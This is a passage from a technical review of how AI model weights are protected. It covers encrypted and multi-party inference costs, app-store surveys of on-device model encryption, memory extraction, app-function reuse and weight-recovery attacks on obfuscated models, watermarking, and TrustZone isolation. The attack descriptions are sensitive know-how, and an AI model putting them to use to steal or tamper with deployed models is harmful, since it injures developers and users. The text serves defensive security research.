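| *Cachemir* | Llama-3-8B | one A100 | each output token | under 100 s |
| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small | one H100 | prompt | 4,630 s |
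| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small | one H100 | each output token | 544 s |

At 100 seconds per token, an answer of 100 tokens (a short paragraph) would take almost three hours. The *Cachemir* figure is also an estimate, made by adding up timings of the model's parts. *ROSETTA* reports generating tokens 1.5 to 2.1 times faster than *Cachemir*, mainly by speeding up the non-linear steps, which had taken more than 70% of the time.

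Kanpak and Unat's system takes longer per token, even though GPT-2 small has only about 124 million parameters and Llama-3-8B has 8 billion. This is largely because their system lets the customer go offline, whereas in the other systems the customer's computer has to take part each time the model produces a token.

Running a model on encrypted text also takes a lot of memory. *AEGIS* (2026) found that for an input of 2,048 tokens, BERT-Base, a small language model with about 110 million parameters, needs more than 700 GB for its weights alone, because the server must convert them into a form that works with ciphertexts. In *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026), a single graphics chip took 1.86 hours to classify one encrypted DNA sequence. This was a single run without a real network between client and server, so it is weak evidence of how a working service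 would perform.

Multi-party systems need less computation but far more communication. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) collected the results of 62 systems. The figures below come from three of the best known of these, which ran models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

| System | Parties | Time per token | Data sent per token |
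|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA (2023) | three servers on a fast local network | 164 s | 2.1 GB |
| SIGMA (2024) | two parties with graphics chips, plus a dealer | 23–38 s | 12–19 GB |
| BumbleBee (2025) | customer and server, ordinary processors | 832 s | 5.6 GB |

SIGMA's times leave out its preparation. A trusted dealer must first supply 255 to 419 GB of random material for each query, and delivering it takes much longer than the computation. The 52 seconds per token for NEXUS, a homomorphic system from 2025, is an average over 32 queries processed together. Das and colleagues estimate that a single query would take about 28 minutes per token.

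Newer hybrid systems send less data. *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports sending 1.4 to 30.4 times less than earlier hybrids during the computation. But Das and colleagues warn against ranking systems by such figures. Of the 1,891 pairs among their 62 systems, they found only one whose published results were directly comparable, and in that pair one team had rebuilt the other's system.

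The largest model any of these systems ran under conventional cryptographic protection had 13 billion parameters, a record that has stood since 2024. Das and colleagues extrapolate that a 70-billion-parameter model would need 18 to 58 GB of communication per token in the interactive systems. On a 100-megabit connection, sending the data for each token would take 24 to 77 minutes, however fast the processors were. Das and colleagues put the overall slowdown at 1,000 to 100,000 times. TEEs hide data from a server's operator with much less overhead, but the customer then has to trust the hardware.

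### Who is protected from whom

In its usual form, homomorphic encryption protects the customer's prompt from the server. Fan and colleagues do not try to protect the model. They keep the weights unencrypted on the server and treat them as public in their security analysis. *Cachemir* and *ROSETTA* are also designed to keep the weights secret from the customer, as are many multi-party systems. According to Das and colleagues, 49 of the 62 systems protect both the input and the model.

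None of this gives the developer a practical way to hide a model from the owner of the phone it runs on. The developer could ship encrypted weights and let the phone compute on them, but the answers would be encrypted under the developer's key. The phone would have to send every answer back to the developer for decryption, so the app would still need a server and would be far slower than an ordinary API.

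Systems with several servers also depend on the operators not colluding. If the operators of servers A and B in the example shared their numbers, they could add 15 and 8 to get the applicant's income.

Customers still receive the model's answers, and encryption may make it easier to extract the model from them. If the server returns all the logits in encrypted form, the customer can decrypt the complete list, which Carlini and colleagues had to reconstruct through many queries. A provider that cannot read the prompts will also find it harder to spot a customer who is copying or misusing the model. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) tries to restore some of this oversight by screening encrypted prompts for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safety rules.

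Even when every number is encrypted, the server may still learn some information, such as the length of the prompt. Mixture-of-experts models can leak more, because they send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, and which ones a token activates reveals something about the text. *SecMoE* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the server could see this choice in existing two-party protocols, and presents a protocol that hides it.

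Most of these guarantees also assume that everyone follows the protocol. Of the 62 systems, 55 protect only against parties who are curious but honest, and 4 protect against parties who cheat. In the lending example, server A could add 5 to its result, and the applicant would get a score of 16 instead of 11 without being able to tell. A server using homomorphic encryption could run a smaller model than the one the customer paid for. Some protocols detect such cheating, but they add substantially to an already high overhead.

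## Surveys of apps: how models on phones are protected

No practical cryptography hides a model from the owner of the phone that runs it, so app developers either use weaker protection or leave the model unprotected. Researchers have studied what developers do by downloading many apps and examining their contents. In the largest surveys, most models were not encrypted, and researchers could still use many of those that were.

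### How a scanner recognises an encrypted model

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, collected 46,753 Android apps, 12,711 of them from Google Play and the rest from two Chinese stores, Tencent My App and 360 Mobile Assistant. The stores had listed these apps as trending, new or recently updated. The team's scanner, ModelXRay, unpacked each app and searched its program libraries for words that suggest machine learning, such as "tensorflow", the name of a common framework. It then picked out likely model files by name and folder, and discarded any of 8 kilobytes or less.

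To decide whether a file was encrypted, ModelXRay measured its entropy, which reflects how evenly the file uses the 256 possible values of a byte. If p_b is the share of bytes with value b, the entropy is

H = −Σ_b p_b · log₂ p_b

A file that used only four byte values, each equally often, would have an entropy of 2. Encryption makes a file look random, so all 256 values appear about equally often and the entropy is close to its maximum of 8. Unencrypted models typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5. Sun and colleagues set the threshold for encryption at 7.99 and ruled out compressed files, which can also score high.

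One survey found 1,468 apps with models on the device. In 602 of them (41%), the models were unencrypted, so anyone could take them by downloading and unpacking the app. The true number of apps with models was probably higher, because the survey's scanner missed 30 of 219 apps known to contain models in a test.

The 41% figure combines stores with very different encryption rates. About three-quarters of the apps with models came from 360 Mobile Assistant, where 66% encrypted them, compared with only 26% on Google Play. Differences in suppliers explain part of the gap. Many Chinese apps used face-recognition software from SenseTime, which sells ready-made models, and more than 79% of the apps built on its framework had encrypted models, compared with about 20% of apps using TensorFlow.

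### Reading encrypted models from memory

An app must decrypt its model to run it, so Sun and colleagues built a second tool, ModelXtractor, to search apps' memory for decrypted models while the apps ran on the researchers' own phones. It recognised a model by typical layer names, or by a block of memory the same size as the encrypted file. In 12 of the 15 cases they list, the decrypted model was still readable in memory when the app was about to release that memory.

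The paper's summary gives a success rate of 66% for apps that protect their models, a figure that *NeuroDeX* still cited in 2025. The percentage is based on much smaller counts than readers might expect.

| Stage | Apps |
|---|---|
| Apps with encrypted models, according to the scanner | 866 |
| Apps chosen for the memory test | 82 |
| Apps whose AI feature the researchers got to run | 29 |
| Apps from which they extracted a model | 18 |

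The 18 successes are 62% of 29 and 22% of 82. Many of the failures had nothing to do with security. Some Chinese loan and banking apps, for example, demanded a local phone number or bank account before starting the feature that used the model. The researchers also favoured apps that looked easy and allowed about two hours for each, so their success rate can't be applied to all 866 apps. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that memory extraction often failed on real apps, which is another reason for caution. But ModelXtractor was deliberately simple, and a thief could spend weeks on one valuable model.

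Extracting one model can expose many apps, because suppliers sell the same encrypted file to many customers. The extracted models also appeared in other apps, 347 in all. Another file, used to check that a live person and not a photograph is in front of the camera, appeared in 81 apps. Extra layers of encryption did not help much. One lending app encrypted each model and then encrypted the bundle, but the models were still readable in memory.

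Sun and colleagues contacted 12 major vendors and heard back from five. Two said they had no practical way to protect their models, and one of those was waiting for hardware support.

### What a stolen model is worth

The same paper estimates how much a thief saves by not developing a model. Labelling 750,000 images would cost at least $9,000, five engineers would cost $725,000 for a year, and storage and computing would add $38,040, for a total of $772,040. Salaries make up 94% of this, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how many engineers the model needs and for how long. A thief who would otherwise have bought a licence saves less. Face++, another supplier of face-recognition software, charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for unlimited offline use.

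The paper's headline figure of "millions of dollars" is a potential loss, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their financial analysis is subjective. They did not observe anyone stealing a model. Their closest evidence is 60 cases in which different companies used the same software licence, including one shared by 12 companies. They consider illegal use likely, though some of these companies may have shared a contractor or owner.

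### Using a model without extracting it

Ren, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *DeMistify*, asked whether an outsider could use an app's model without taking it out of the app. Among 427,471 popular free apps on Google Play as of September 2021, they found 2,207 with AI features that run on the phone. They then removed apps that crashed or had no recognisable AI feature, leaving 1,511.

"Reuse" here means making the installed app run its model on an input of the attacker's choosing and return the result. For example, a finance app that lets customers log in with their faces checks its software licence, loads the model and passes it a picture from the camera. DeMistify finds the app's functions for these steps, works out their order and calls them with a different picture. The licence check still passes because the app is running it, and the attacker never needs to see the weights. Pastuszak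 did much the same by hand with an encrypted model on an iPhone.

This worked for 1,250 of the 1,511 apps, or 83%.

| How the app stored its models | Apps | Reused |
|---|---|---|
| Readable, in a common format | 401 | 274 (68%) |
| Custom format | 1,025 | 940 (92%) |
| Encrypted | 85 | 38 (45%) |

Apps with encrypted models resisted the attack more often, but there were only 85 of them. The table also doesn't show that encryption was the reason, since apps with custom model formats resisted less often than apps with no protection. Ren and colleagues attribute most of the failed attacks to the limits of their own tools. The attack worked on 88% of the apps that renamed their functions to hide what they do, a common form of obfuscation, and on 76% of those that did not.

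A thief could run such an app on a server and sell access to its model. Reuse also removes any limit on the number of queries, which makes it easier to train a copy. Ren and colleagues trained copies of one app's smile detector on the detector's answers, then used the copies to design pictures meant to fool the original. Pictures designed with a copy trained on 3,000 images fooled the original 11% of the time, compared with 42% for a copy trained on 24,000.

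### Why the surveys disagree about encryption

*An Empirical Study of AI Techniques in Mobile Applications* (Li, Dang and colleagues, 2024) searched a much larger collection, the 7.26 million apps in the research archive AndroZoo. It identified 56,682 AI apps, about 23% of which relied on cloud AI services. All three surveys used an entropy threshold of 7.99, but their results differ widely.

| Survey | Source of the apps | Model files classed as encrypted |
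|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Google Play and two Chinese stores | 23% or 35% (the paper's percentage and counts disagree) |
| Ren and colleagues | Popular free apps on Google Play | 2% |
| Li and colleagues | AndroZoo, mostly Google Play | 0.25% |

Some of the difference comes from the Chinese stores, which have many face-recognition apps, and some comes from whether apps or model files are counted. An app may contain dozens of model files and encrypt only one, so the share of apps that use encryption can be much higher than the share of files that are encrypted. In Ren and colleagues' sample, 5.6% of apps used encryption and 2% of model files were encrypted.

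The entropy test may also miss some encrypted models. A very small encrypted file can score below 7.99 because it is too short for the 256 possible byte values to appear about equally often. Li and colleagues tried to open 50 files that the test had classed as encrypted, and none would open, but they did not report checking files classed as unencrypted. Another 37% of the models in Ren and colleagues' survey were in custom formats that common software could not read, which offers some protection but doesn't count as encryption.

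Many unencrypted models contain nothing secret. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) notes that developers often start from free public models because training their own is expensive. Li and colleagues found 175 apps that used a public model with only its name changed. They looked only for exact matches with 90 public models, so they would have missed any model that a developer had trained further. Huang and colleagues point to Gemma 4, whose E2B and E4B versions Google designed for phones. Google publishes Gemma's weights, so a developer who ships the model unchanged gains nothing by encrypting it, though the app may still need protection against tampering. A developer who has trained it further on private data has a reason to keep the new weights secret.

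All three surveys are also old. Ren and colleagues examined apps from 2021, and Li and colleagues' yearly figures end in the same year. Yet a 2026 review by Huang and colleagues still included ModelXRay, ModelXtractor and DeMistify in its list of model-stealing research. The extracted models that Sun and colleagues list ranged from 60 kilobytes to 20 megabytes and mostly handled faces, documents and photographs. A language model is far larger and may be worth more to a thief, so its developer has more reason to protect it, unless it is an open model like Gemma.

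Developers could also limit the damage from theft by replacing their models often, but few seem to have done so. Of 23,466 apps that Li and colleagues checked for changes, 4,818 had received an update and only 2,225 a new model.

### iPhone apps and Core ML encryption

In *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2023) collected 2,907 iPhone apps up to September 2022 and found 1,883 working models in 334 of them. Of these apps, 2,312 were top free apps, and 190 of those (8%) contained models. The rest of the sample over-represents apps with AI, because the researchers searched for typical AI features and for iPhone versions of Android apps with models. The average model was 0.45 megabytes, and most worked on images.

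These figures don't show how many iPhone developers encrypt their models, because Hu and colleagues counted a model only if they could load it and run it on random data, a test that an encrypted file would normally fail. They also showed that hiding the weights is not enough to protect a model from manipulation. They attacked ten Core ML models whose weights they treated as hidden, and fooled all ten, with an average success rate of 75%.

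According to Pastuszak, when a developer builds an app, Apple's tools compile the model, encrypt it with AES-128 (a standard cipher with a 128-bit key) and upload the key to Apple. The phone's later request for the key identifies the model and the developer's team. FairPlay, Apple's digital rights management system, handles the key and decrypts the model. Its heavily obfuscated code stopped Pastuszak from getting the key.

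The model is therefore readable on the developer's computer before encryption and in the phone's memory after the app loads it. Pastuszak does not describe trying to copy the decrypted weights from memory, so his failure to get the key is little evidence of how hard that would be. He says that if a developer leaves encryption off, an attacker can extract the model file from the app and, with some reverse engineering, make it work in another app.

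### Models built into the operating system

Apple also ships its own models with its operating systems, for jobs such as filtering text messages, ranking search results and managing the battery. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,137 models and model parts from system software for iPhones, iPads, Apple TVs and Macs, and from a real iPhone and a virtual one. Some models are built into the operating system, while others are separate downloads that Apple can update independently.

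They found readable weights in 368 of the 1,137 items. These included 281 files of raw numbers, about 370 megabytes in total. In 43 of those files, every number they sampled was the same, so these files may not hold weights at all. Without them, the total is 238 files and 177 megabytes. The other 769 items are not necessarily encrypted. For separate weight files, the test looked for 32-bit numbers, so it could miss a model stored at lower precision even if its weights were just as easy to read.

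Some of these models could be obtained without breaking into a phone, because Apple distributes its system software publicly. Agyemang and colleagues also converted 155 of the compiled models into a form that ran in Apple's ordinary developer tools. All 22 iPad models in one older format were identical to the iPhone versions, so someone who studies one copy learns about both devices.

Apple makes it harder to tamper with the models inside the operating system. It keeps them on a part of the phone's storage that is read-only while the phone runs, and the phone checks a cryptographic seal on that part at startup. The seal doesn't stop anyone from reading the files.

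Most of these models perform one narrow task, and Apple may consider their weights hardly worth hiding. The results may not apply to the general-purpose language models that now come with phones and browsers, such as Apple's foundation model and Google's Gemini Nano, which cost far more to develop.

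## Laboratory tests of software protection on devices

Encryption no longer protects a model once the phone has decrypted its file, so researchers have also tried to disguise the model itself. Theory rules out an obfuscator that can hide every program, but a disguise might still make a particular model too much trouble to steal. Several teams have built such disguises and tested them in the laboratory.

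### Made-up names and decoy layers

Zhou, Grundy and colleagues (2023), in *ModelObfuscator*, worked with TensorFlow Lite, the most common format for models on Android. A general-purpose library inside the app reads the model's file and does the arithmetic. The researchers' tool rewrites both the file and the library in five ways:

- It gives every layer a random name such as "Tozwyu" in place of its real type.
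- It moves the weights out of the file and into the library's compiled code.
- It states false sizes for the layers' outputs.
- It adds false connections between layers.
- It adds decoy layers that have no effect on the answer.

The team tested this on ten image models, including a fruit recogniser and a skin cancer classifier taken from Android apps. Three conversion tools could each translate nine or ten of the unprotected models into another format, and a published method for reading the model file worked on all ten. Another attack, which searches the internet for a similar public model, succeeded on eight. With all five changes in place, none of these attacks worked on any model.

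The disguised models gave exactly the same outputs as the originals on 1,000 random inputs. On average they took about 1% longer to run and used 20% more memory. The model and library together grew by 3.2 to 59.8 megabytes, mainly because every renamed layer needs its own copy of the code that runs it. The team took these measurements on a workstation, so the results may differ on a phone.

The security result is weaker than it looks, because renaming the layers was enough by itself to stop the three conversion tools and the file reader. This suggests that the tools failed because they did not support the renamed layer types, which might not stop a person. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that someone could still reverse-engineer the library, but expected this to take a lot of manual work.

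A year later, largely the same team automated that work in *DynaMO* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Their attack relies on the library having to find the right code for each layer, whatever the layer is called, and give that code the correct weights. Their tool, DLModelExplorer, records the weights as the running library loads them. To find the decoys, it disables one layer at a time and checks whether the model's output changes. On the same ten models, it recovered 98.76% of the weights and told real layers from decoys with 99.89% accuracy, taking 5 to 20 minutes per model.

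The 2023 tests were accurate for the tools of the time but a poor guide to what an attacker who studied the defence could do. This problem is common when researchers test their own defence. Their tests can establish that a protected model still works and how much slower it runs, because anyone can repeat those measurements. They can also show that particular attacks fail. But the researchers choose the attacks and have little reason to look hard for one that succeeds, although this team, unusually, did look.

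The 2024 attack was also a laboratory result. The team attacked models it had disguised itself, and it knew where the library loads its weights because TensorFlow Lite's source code is public. Also obfuscating the library's code, as the 2023 paper recommended, would probably have made the attack harder. In their 2026 survey, Huang and colleagues find that many attacks on phone models rely on strong assumptions about how the model is deployed, and that existing defences give only partial protection and have significant drawbacks.

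*Model-less Is the Best Model* (2024), another paper led by Zhou, removes the model file. Its tool, CustomDLCoder, follows a model as it runs in the library, extracts the small pieces of code that each layer uses, and assembles them into a program that runs only that model. An attacker then has no model file to find and no standard library to watch. However, the weights still have to be somewhere in the program or its memory, so this only makes them take longer to find.

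### Coupling layers so that their disguises cancel

The 2024 attack worked because every layer received its true weights before it ran. A developer can disguise a layer's weights by multiplying them by a secret number and dividing the layer's result by the same number, but ordinary models don't have this division step, so an attacker who watches the program can spot it and read the number. On the MindSpore platform, a protected model computes correctly only if the app supplies an additional input. Zhou and colleagues point out that an attacker can find that input by reverse-engineering the app.

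DynaMO, the defence they propose, hides the correction in the weights of another layer. Suppose that a model has two layers, each with two inputs and two outputs, and that neither has a bias. If A holds the first layer's weights and B the second's, the model multiplies its input by B·A. The developer can choose any matrix S that has an inverse, replace A with S·A and replace B with B·S⁻¹. The two changes cancel:

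(B·S⁻¹)·(S·A) = B·A

The table shows this for the input (1, 1). Each pair of weights is one row of a matrix.

| Version | First layer | Second layer | Result after first layer | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 2), (3, 4) | (1, 2), (1, 0) | (3, 7) | (17, 3) |
| Scaled by 10 | (10, 20), (30, 40) | (0.1, 0.2), (0.1, 0) | (30, 70) | (17, 3) |
| Mixed, with S = (2, 1), (1, 1) | (5, 8), (4, 6) | (−1, 3), (1, −1) | (13, 10) | (17, 3) |

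In all three versions, multiplying the second matrix by the first gives (7, 10), (1, 2), so the final results are the same for every input. The weights of each layer and the numbers passed between layers differ between the versions.

DynaMO uses only the simpler change, scaling by a single number. One practical reason is that most networks have a ReLU or a similar function between layers. A ReLU acts on each number separately, so a general mixture would not cancel in the next layer.

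Even scaling can produce wrong results. Many phone models use a ReLU that also caps its output at 6. If the true value is 4 and the disguise doubles it to 8, the cap cuts it to 6, and halving it gives 3 instead of 4. DynaMO avoids this by scaling down before such a ReLU, then using an added layer to scale the result back up and apply the cap again. A value of 4 becomes 2 and then 4 again. A value of 8 becomes 4, then 8, and the second cap brings it down to the correct 6.

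The tool picks pairs of layers at random, and the two layers in a pair need not be adjacent. One of them can be a decoy. Disabling a paired decoy changes the model's answer, so the test that exposed decoys in the earlier scheme no longer works. Zhou and colleagues report that DynaMO is far more secure than earlier obfuscation and adds negligible overhead.

How much this hinders a thief depends on what counts as success. When measuring its own attack, the team counted a weight as extracted only if it was within 0.0001 of the original. By that standard, a thief who copies the scaled first layer in the table has extracted nothing, but the copied weights (10, 20, 30 and 40) are in the same proportions as the originals. If the thief also copies the second layer, the two layers together give the right answer for every input.

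The same holds for a model of any size. Someone who records every step the phone carries out, with the numbers it uses, can repeat the steps elsewhere and so has a functionally equivalent copy. DynaMO makes the recording harder to interpret and could stop someone from matching the weights to a public model, but it cannot prevent this kind of copying. Some other schemes try to prevent it by keeping part of the secret in hardware.

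### Attacks carried from one phone to another

Obfuscation that preserves all of a model's answers also preserves its mistakes. An attacker can study the model on their own phone and design an adversarial example, an input with small changes that make the model give a wrong answer. Since everyone who installs the app gets the same model, the same input will cause the same error on their phones.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, try to prevent this by giving each user a different version of the model. Their tool, VeilNN, disguises the model's structure by adding groups of neurons whose effects cancel out and by splitting, merging and inserting layers. These changes don't affect the model's answers, but VeilNN also makes small random changes to the weights, which alter some of them. Each version is meant to do the same job but make different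 mistakes.

The team tested VeilNN on image classifiers, using five methods to make adversarial examples on one version of a model and then trying them on other versions. At the recommended strength of disguise, 49.19% of the attacks failed on average, ranging from 43.74% to 57.71% depending on the method. The team describes this average as "defense success" in the paper's summary, though just over half of the attacks still worked.

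The results also depended on which model the attacker had.

| Model the attacker has | Model under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| One user's version | Other users' versions | 45.51% |
| The original | Users' versions | 80.03% |
| One user's version | The original | 41.61% |

The second row matters most in practice. If a developer adopts VeilNN for an app that is already on the market, anyone who kept an old copy has the original model. An attacker could also install the app on several phones and look for inputs that fool every phone's version of the model. Zhang and colleagues recognise that someone might compare versions to reconstruct the original, and they vary the layers partly to prevent this. But the success rates they report come from examples made on one version at a time.

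VeilNN did better than the alternatives tested, stopping 56.92% of the weakest attacks and 35.29% of the strongest. Retraining a separate model for each user, which takes much more computation, stopped 44.29% and 29.83%. Adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist attack inputs by including them in its training, stopped none, because every phone still had the same model. ModelObfuscator and CustomDLCoder also gave no protection against attacks carried from one phone to another, as expected, since neither was designed to change the model's answers.

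The method reduces accuracy somewhat. The paper gives several figures for the loss, all below 5 percentage points at the recommended strength. The developer would also have to deliver a different file to every user.

### Marking a model after its release

Developers usually add a watermark while training the model, but many app developers do not know how. *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the app store add the watermark for them, using only the finished app.

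The first obstacle is that TensorFlow Lite models are read-only. Google's software can run them but cannot edit or train them. But the format's layout is public, so THEMIS uses it to generate code that unpacks the file into editable data and then repacks the data into a new, valid file. The restriction is therefore more a missing feature than a security measure, and an attacker can use the same method to change the weights maliciously.

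The second obstacle is choosing the new weights without training. The watermark is a trigger, such as a small square in a corner of the picture, that makes the model give a chosen wrong answer. THEMIS gets the model's scores for pictures with the trigger. If a picture scores 6 for "stop sign" and 1 for "go straight", THEMIS swaps the two. The last layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds a bias, so THEMIS can find weights that produce the swapped scores by solving linear equations, as in the lender example. When no exact solution exists, a standard method finds the closest one.

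To test a suspect app, the store feeds it pictures with the trigger and counts how many get the chosen wrong answer. If at least 40% do, the store concludes that the app contains a copy. Huang and colleagues chose this threshold after comparing 100 watermarked models with 100 unmarked ones. The store needs only the app's answers for this test, so a thief cannot avoid it by encrypting the stolen model.

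How much accuracy a model loses depends on how much suitable data the store can find. If the store finds none, THEMIS takes AI-generated pictures from a public collection and uses the model itself to label them. The table gives the range across three model designs and four sets of images.

| Data available to the store | Pictures with the trigger that get the chosen answer | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
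|---|---|---|
| None | 80–90% | 3.5–12.8 |
| A tenth of the full set | 87–95% | 1.9–6.7 |
| The full set | 93–99% | 0.1–0.9 |

The researchers then tried THEMIS on 403 Android apps from Google Play and successfully marked 327 (81%). An app counted as a success if it still ran and the trigger worked, even if it had become less accurate. One of the apps recognises skin cancer. THEMIS had to mark it without any data, and under that condition the test models lost up to 12.8 points of accuracy, a loss few developers would knowingly accept in a medical app.

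Most of the failures came from apps that resist being rebuilt or that decrypt their models in unfamiliar ways. Encryption in general was less of an obstacle. The team extracted 19 of the 21 encrypted models in these apps, while Sun and colleagues' method from ModelXtractor recovered only 7.

The watermark also creates a danger. In a traffic-sign app, the marked model classified a stop sign with the trigger as "go straight". The owner must therefore keep the trigger secret, but testing a suspect app exposes the trigger to software that the suspected thief controls.

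Huang and colleagues trained new models on the marked model's answers, as a thief might, and found that the mark survived. In these copies, the trigger still worked on at least 82% of pictures, well above the threshold. That is surprisingly high, since a thief who never submits the trigger gets no examples of its effect.

The THEMIS team did not test further training or pruning (removing less important weights) of the stolen model itself, arguing that a read-only model allows neither. This is the weakest part of their argument, because THEMIS itself makes such models writable. In the ModelObfuscator experiments, ordinary conversion tools also turned unprotected TensorFlow Lite models into a format that supports training. Conversion alone may not remove the mark, since the trigger still worked in the one app where the THEMIS team converted a marked model to another format. But conversion gives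 the thief a model to retrain, and it is unknown how much retraining the mark would survive.

A thief could also filter the model's inputs or outputs without changing the model. The stolen app might blur or crop each picture before the model sees it, or withhold answers to pictures that look doctored. Even an imperfect filter could be enough. If the trigger works on 90 of 100 test pictures and the filter blocks it on 51 of those, it works on only 39, and the app is not identified as stolen. The team did not test this either.

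## Laboratory tests of hardware isolation on devices

Software obfuscation cannot stop a phone's owner from recording every step of a model's computation and repeating it elsewhere. A trusted execution environment (TEE) can hide some of those steps. Researchers have tried running the whole model in a TEE, running only the sensitive part there, and having the TEE send disguised computations to a faster processor outside it.

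### TrustZone's two worlds

The usual TEE on phones is TrustZone, which Arm builds into its processor designs. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how TrustZone divides a phone into a normal world, which runs the main operating system and the apps, and a secure world, which runs a much smaller operating system and a few trusted programs. Hardware controllers block the normal world, including its operating system, from any memory or device that belongs to the secure world.

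Phone makers designed the secure world for small jobs such as checking a fingerprint. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, put the secure world's usual memory at 16 to 64 megabytes. The language model Llama-3-8B needs about 8 gigabytes even at one byte per weight. A phone has at most 24 gigabytes, so setting aside that much permanently would leave too little for everything else. Borrowing the memory when needed is slow because TrustZone can protect only eight regions, each an unbroken stretch of memory, so the phone first has to move other apps' data.

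Isolation can also make a model slow. Phones run models on a neural processing unit (NPU), a chip built for this arithmetic, but the NPU is usually assigned to the normal world because ordinary apps use it too. Without the NPU, Wang and colleagues' test board took 164 seconds to read a 512-token prompt with Llama-3-8B. Using the NPU made reading prompts 12.5 times faster, but writing the answer only 1.3 times faster.

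### The whole model inside

Early designs worked within these limits. For example, Offline Model Guard, the 2020 system that delivers an encrypted model to an attested environment, also runs the whole model in that environment.

TZ-LLM does the same for language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The obvious method, loading the model into the secure world for each request, delays the first word of Llama-3-8B's answer by 11.6 seconds. Clearing the memory takes up to 4.2 seconds of this, starting the software takes 2.3 seconds, and decryption takes 0.9 seconds. Reading the file from storage takes most of the rest.

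TZ-LLM avoids much of the delay by doing these jobs at the same time. A language model uses its layers in a fixed order, so the phone can fetch and decrypt the second layer while it computes the first. After an answer, the phone keeps the first layers in secure memory until other apps need the space, so the next answer can start sooner.

The secure world needs a driver, the software that operates a chip, to use the NPU. The board's full driver and the code it depends on total about 60,000 lines, and a mistake in any of them could expose the model. TZ-LLM leaves scheduling and power management to the ordinary driver and puts only about 1,000 lines in the secure world. This small driver locks the normal world out of the NPU, runs one job and then returns control of the chip.

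On three sets of realistic prompts, the first token took 5.2% to 28.3% longer than without protection, and later tokens came 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly. The first-token comparison is with an unprotected model that also has to be loaded from storage for each request. Compared with an unprotected model already in memory, the first token took 8.1% to 21.2% longer on two sets of prompts, but the overhead was 2.5 to 3.7 times on a set of short chat messages and reached 8.5 times across all tests. Keeping more layers in secure memory reduces this overhead but leaves less memory for other apps.

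These measurements come from an Orange Pi, a small hobbyist computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, not from a phone. They provide little evidence about security, which Wang and colleagues support by reasoning through possible attacks. Their analysis leaves out physical attacks, although TrustZone does not encrypt its memory and someone who reads the memory chips directly could recover the weights. Software in the normal world can also observe how much memory each layer requests and how long each NPU job takes, which Wang and colleagues expect to reveal at most the model's structure. The phone's owner can still distil the model.

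TZ-LLM requires small changes to the phone's system software, which an app developer cannot make on other people's phones. The team added 112 lines of code to the secure operating system and 364 to the Linux kernel, the core of the phone's normal operating system. The prototype runs on OpenHarmony, an open-source mobile system. The team also examined an open-source driver for Qualcomm's NPUs and concluded that they could split it in the same way.

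*FlexServe* (2026) addresses the same two shortages. It creates secure memory and a secure NPU that the normal operating system can allocate and reclaim but never read. It protects memory in small pages, so the system can allocate and reclaim it more flexibly.

### Only the sensitive part inside

Other designs save memory and time by putting less of the model in the TEE. DarkneTZ, from 2020, can run a network's last layers in TrustZone and the earlier ones outside. NNSplitter, from 2023, divides the model by individual weights rather than by layer. It changes a few weights in the exposed copy, and the TEE corrects the results.

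Suppose a neuron's true weights are 2, 5 and 3, and the exposed copy has 2, 9 and 3. For the input (1, 1, 1), the processor outside the TEE returns 14. The TEE stores only the 4 added to the second weight. It multiplies this by the second input and subtracts the result from 14, which gives the correct total of 10. A scheme from 2021 changes about 1% of the weights in this way.

These designs assume that the exposed part of a model is of little use without the hidden part. This assumption often fails because developers tend to start from a public model and train it further on their own data (fine-tuning). An attacker who recognises the public model can keep the exposed layers, replace the hidden ones with the public versions and train the combination on some of the protected model's answers. The attacker does not need the exact hidden weights because this training makes up much of the difference.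 *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) showed that attacks with public models can defeat this kind of partial protection.

The public model also helps an attacker find individual changed weights. If the public weights for the neuron above are 2.1, 5.2 and 2.9, the exposed 9 stands out. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, use this comparison in an attack called Collapse. It marks the weights that differ most from the public ones, then repairs the model by training it on a set of examples labelled by the protected model, no larger than 1% of the original training data.

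*No Privacy Left Outside* also proposed a defence, TEESlice, which trains the model so that the parameters sent outside the TEE contain nothing private. Wang and colleagues object that TEESlice requires changes to the model and still leaves some parameters exposed. The exposure matters little if those parameters are of no use to a thief. Having to change the model is a bigger obstacle for developers who have already trained one.

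*TensorShield* (2025) shields only a model's most critical blocks of weights. It reports running 5.85 times faster than earlier schemes on average, and up to 25.35 times faster, with 58.66% less energy and no loss of accuracy. It also claims to defend fully against model stealing and against membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in the training data. This security claim holds only if no later attack can exploit the unshielded blocks.

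### Sending blinded work to a faster processor

Tramèr and Boneh's Slalom (2019) uses the TEE to control the computation but sends the heavy multiplications to an untrusted graphics chip. It hides the input from the chip but does not hide the weights. A layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W. The TEE adds random numbers r to x, sends x + r to the chip, receives W(x + r) and subtracts Wr, which it has calculated in advance, to get Wx.

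Take a layer with the weights (2, 1) and (1, 3), and the input (3, 5). All arithmetic is modulo 23.

| Step | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Input x | 3 | 5 |
| Random numbers r | 15 | 9 |
| Sent to the graphics chip: x + r | 18 | 14 |
| Returned: W(x + r) | 4 | 14 |
| Calculated in advance: Wr | 16 | 19 |
| Difference: Wx | 11 | 18 |

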